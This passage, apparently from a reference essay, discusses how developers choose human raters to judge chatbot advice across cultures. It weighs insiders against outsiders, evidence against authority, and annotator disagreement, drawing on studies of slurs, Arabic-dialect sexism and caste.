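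The advice about the father raises all of these questions. For such a task, Coyne recommends collecting each kind of judgement separately. People who know Chinese law and pensions could check the facts, a representative sample could judge whether the wording is disrespectful, and the designers could set the tone. A body with a mandate could decide how far the chatbot should encourage family care. Someone must still decide how much each score counts, and Coyne accepts that this again raises the question of who should decide.

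Raters could both supply evidence and hold authority, as juries do. A jury's verdict has force both because juries tend to find the truth and because of how courts select them. Authority conflicts with extension, however, because a developer can't claim that raters speak for the public after removing those who disagreed with its staff. If a company did this with Chinese raters and then announced that Chinese people had chosen its advice on care homes, it would be shifting responsibility onto people who had no real power to decide.

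Vague instructions can accidentally give raters different roles. If raters are asked only whether the advice is "harmless", one may apply company policy, another may guess what Chinese families think, and a third may vote for how they want the chatbot to behave.

### Hiring insiders

Hiring Chinese raters seems to solve much of this, and there is a good case for it. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026), a research survey, concludes that models tend to perform better and tests to reveal more when native speakers or other local people take part. Insiders can also have a better claim to judge harm to their own group, as in *ModelCitizens*.

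But insiders may not agree with each other. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, LGBTQIA+, Black and women raters judged posts containing a slur that some members of their own community have reclaimed as a sign of pride or friendship. Each slur had 100 posts and six to nine raters. The table shows the raters' agreement (alpha).

| Community | Is the use derogatory? | Report the post if the author is an insider? | Report the post if the author is an outsider? |
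|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQIA+ people | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Women | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Black people | 0.19 | 0.17 | −0.06 |

Whether a use is derogatory is mainly a question of evidence, while whether a moderation system should report it is closer to a question of authority. The raters agreed little on either question, though the negative agreement score may exaggerate their disagreement if nearly all of them gave the same answer.

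Interviews suggested some reasons for the differences. A trans interviewee thought gay men had reclaimed the anti-gay slur more than trans people had, and so saw it as other people's word. Someone who grew up in Nigeria had heard the anti-gay slur more often than the one aimed at Black people. Another possible reason was missing context. One insider took a post about "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense.

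The study had no outsiders for comparison, so it doesn't show that outsiders would have done as well. The researchers recruited through organisations for Black, queer and women AI researchers, and say they weren't seeking a representative sample. These raters could give useful evidence about the slurs but had no mandate to set a platform's rules.

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, found a similar split among carefully chosen insiders. Three Saudis, three Egyptians and three Moroccans labelled YouTube comments in their own dialect as sexist or not. They labelled about 98% of the clear check cases correctly, yet they split on 34% of all the comments. One Moroccan called 33% of the comments sexist and another 55%. A developer who hired only one of them would get a very different picture of Moroccan opinion depending on which one.

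### Who counts as an insider

Bazaid and Zubiaga first selected raters by country of residence, but some people's labels differed markedly from the rest. They then required raters to have been born in the country, live there and hold its nationality. The stricter rule excludes recent arrivals, but also Moroccans in France, who may read the same comments.

Other projects are less strict. For *CulturALL* (2026), a test of models' cultural knowledge, Chinese volunteers with eight to twenty years of language study covered Korean, Spanish, English and Japanese. Most recruits for *From Local Concepts to Universals* (2024) lived in English-speaking countries such as the United States and Britain. All of them had to belong to a chosen ethnic group and to have lived in the country concerned for five of the past 15 years, so some could have left a decade earlier.

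People who live abroad may differ from those at home, but not in a predictable direction. Xiang and colleagues found that many posters on Zhihu criticised filial piety, whereas all the Chinese only children interviewed overseas for an earlier study endorsed it. They suggest this is because the interviewees were younger and hadn't yet had to care for their parents, and because face-to-face interviews may have discouraged criticism, rather than because of living abroad. *The role of acculturation in the process of advance care planning*, a review of studies of Chinese immigrants, describes some who held tightly to tradition and others who had adopted their new country's norms.

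Nationality is a rough guide to culture, even for people who have never left their country. *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) surveyed 57 papers on culture and language technology and found that 36% used nationality to stand for culture. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2025) criticises this practice for hiding ethnic, linguistic and religious differences within countries. Interviewees in *The role of cultural values and norms in the adoption and implementation* said that handing a parent's care to someone outside the family is unacceptable in parts of China such as Chaoshan. A rater from Shanghai might therefore be an outsider to a user from Chaoshan.

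More detailed categories may not help much in predicting individual judgements. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) tested models that predicted how each rater would label toxic comments, and adding the raters' social and demographic groups didn't significantly improve the predictions. Developers may still need those categories to recruit a representative panel, but they can't assume that members of the same group will judge alike.

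An insider panel can also let a local majority speak for a minority. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) used ten raters in India to check sentences that hint at a person's caste. It recruited them with a filter for country, which doesn't distinguish between people at the top and bottom of the caste hierarchy. In *Beyond Categories of Caste* (2026), two co-authors recall that one sat with everyone else at family gatherings, while the other often had to sit in a place set aside for particular castes. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) notes that privileged Indians may even describe themselves as casteless. Ten such raters could all wrongly agree that a sentence has nothing to do with caste.

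*The Uli Dataset* (2023), a collection of online abuse from India, took the opposite approach. Most of its raters were activists for gender and sexual rights, and at least a third came from Muslim or Dalit backgrounds (Dalits are at the bottom of the caste hierarchy). They were probably more likely than a general sample to notice abuse. But a group made up mostly of activists and residents of large cities doesn't represent India's population. Coyne distinguishes evidence about harm, which calls for a diverse group that includes the people at risk, from authority, which calls for a group that resembles the whole population.

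### What outsiders can notice

Insiders may overlook what they take for granted. *Filial piety and older adult caregiving among Chinese and Chinese-American families* observes that people often pass over the moral and social role of filial piety as common sense or ritual. If a chatbot assumes that the daughter will give up her job, a Chinese rater might see nothing to question, while someone from Ohio might ask why the chatbot never mentioned her career. It is plausible that outsiders have this advantage, but testing it properly would require counting how often each group spots such assumptions.

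People inside a culture may also share an outsider's objection. Xiang and colleagues coded 35 passages from Zhihu as criticism of Confucian ideas about caring for parents. One poster wanted families to adopt values closer to Western ones, while another found it extremely harsh to expect a person in their prime to give up a career. An American who prefers the care home may therefore hold a view that some people in China share. The posters aren't a fair sample, since the site's users are mostly young, urban, educated men, but they show that the norm is in dispute.

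The weight of the American's objection depends on what makes advice harmful. If pressing a daughter to give up her career is harmful whatever her community thinks, outsiders can offer evidence of that harm, though people in her position may be better at recognising it. If the community's standards determine what counts as harm, the objection is at most a reason to ask more people in China, including daughters who have been caregivers.

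### When one culture's raters can stand in for another's

The table below is this reference's own synthesis. It uses Coyne's roles, but Coyne doesn't propose these conditions.

| Role | Evidence that would justify using outsiders | Finding that would rule them out |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | They apply a written rule as the designers do, equally well to questions from both cultures | They apply it differently to foreign families, or can't apply it without local knowledge they lack |
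| Evidence about facts, including what a user meant | They match checked facts and users' own accounts about as often as insiders do | They share a misreading that background information doesn't correct |
| Evidence about a community's views | They predict a representative local survey about as well as insiders do, including the size of minorities | They repeat a stereotype or miss a substantial minority |
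| Authority | The people affected have given them a mandate through a fair procedure | They have neither membership nor a mandate, however accurate they are |

Outsiders with no mandate to decide can still apply rules written by people who have one. Coyne describes Collective Constitutional AI, in which a body chosen to represent the public writes the principles and an AI system applies them. Human raters could apply such principles too. If a representative Chinese panel wrote the rule for advice about care homes, raters in Ohio could use it to score answers, and their scores would follow the panel's judgement instead of the company's. The raters would have to apply the rule as the panel intended and send doubtful cases back to the panel.
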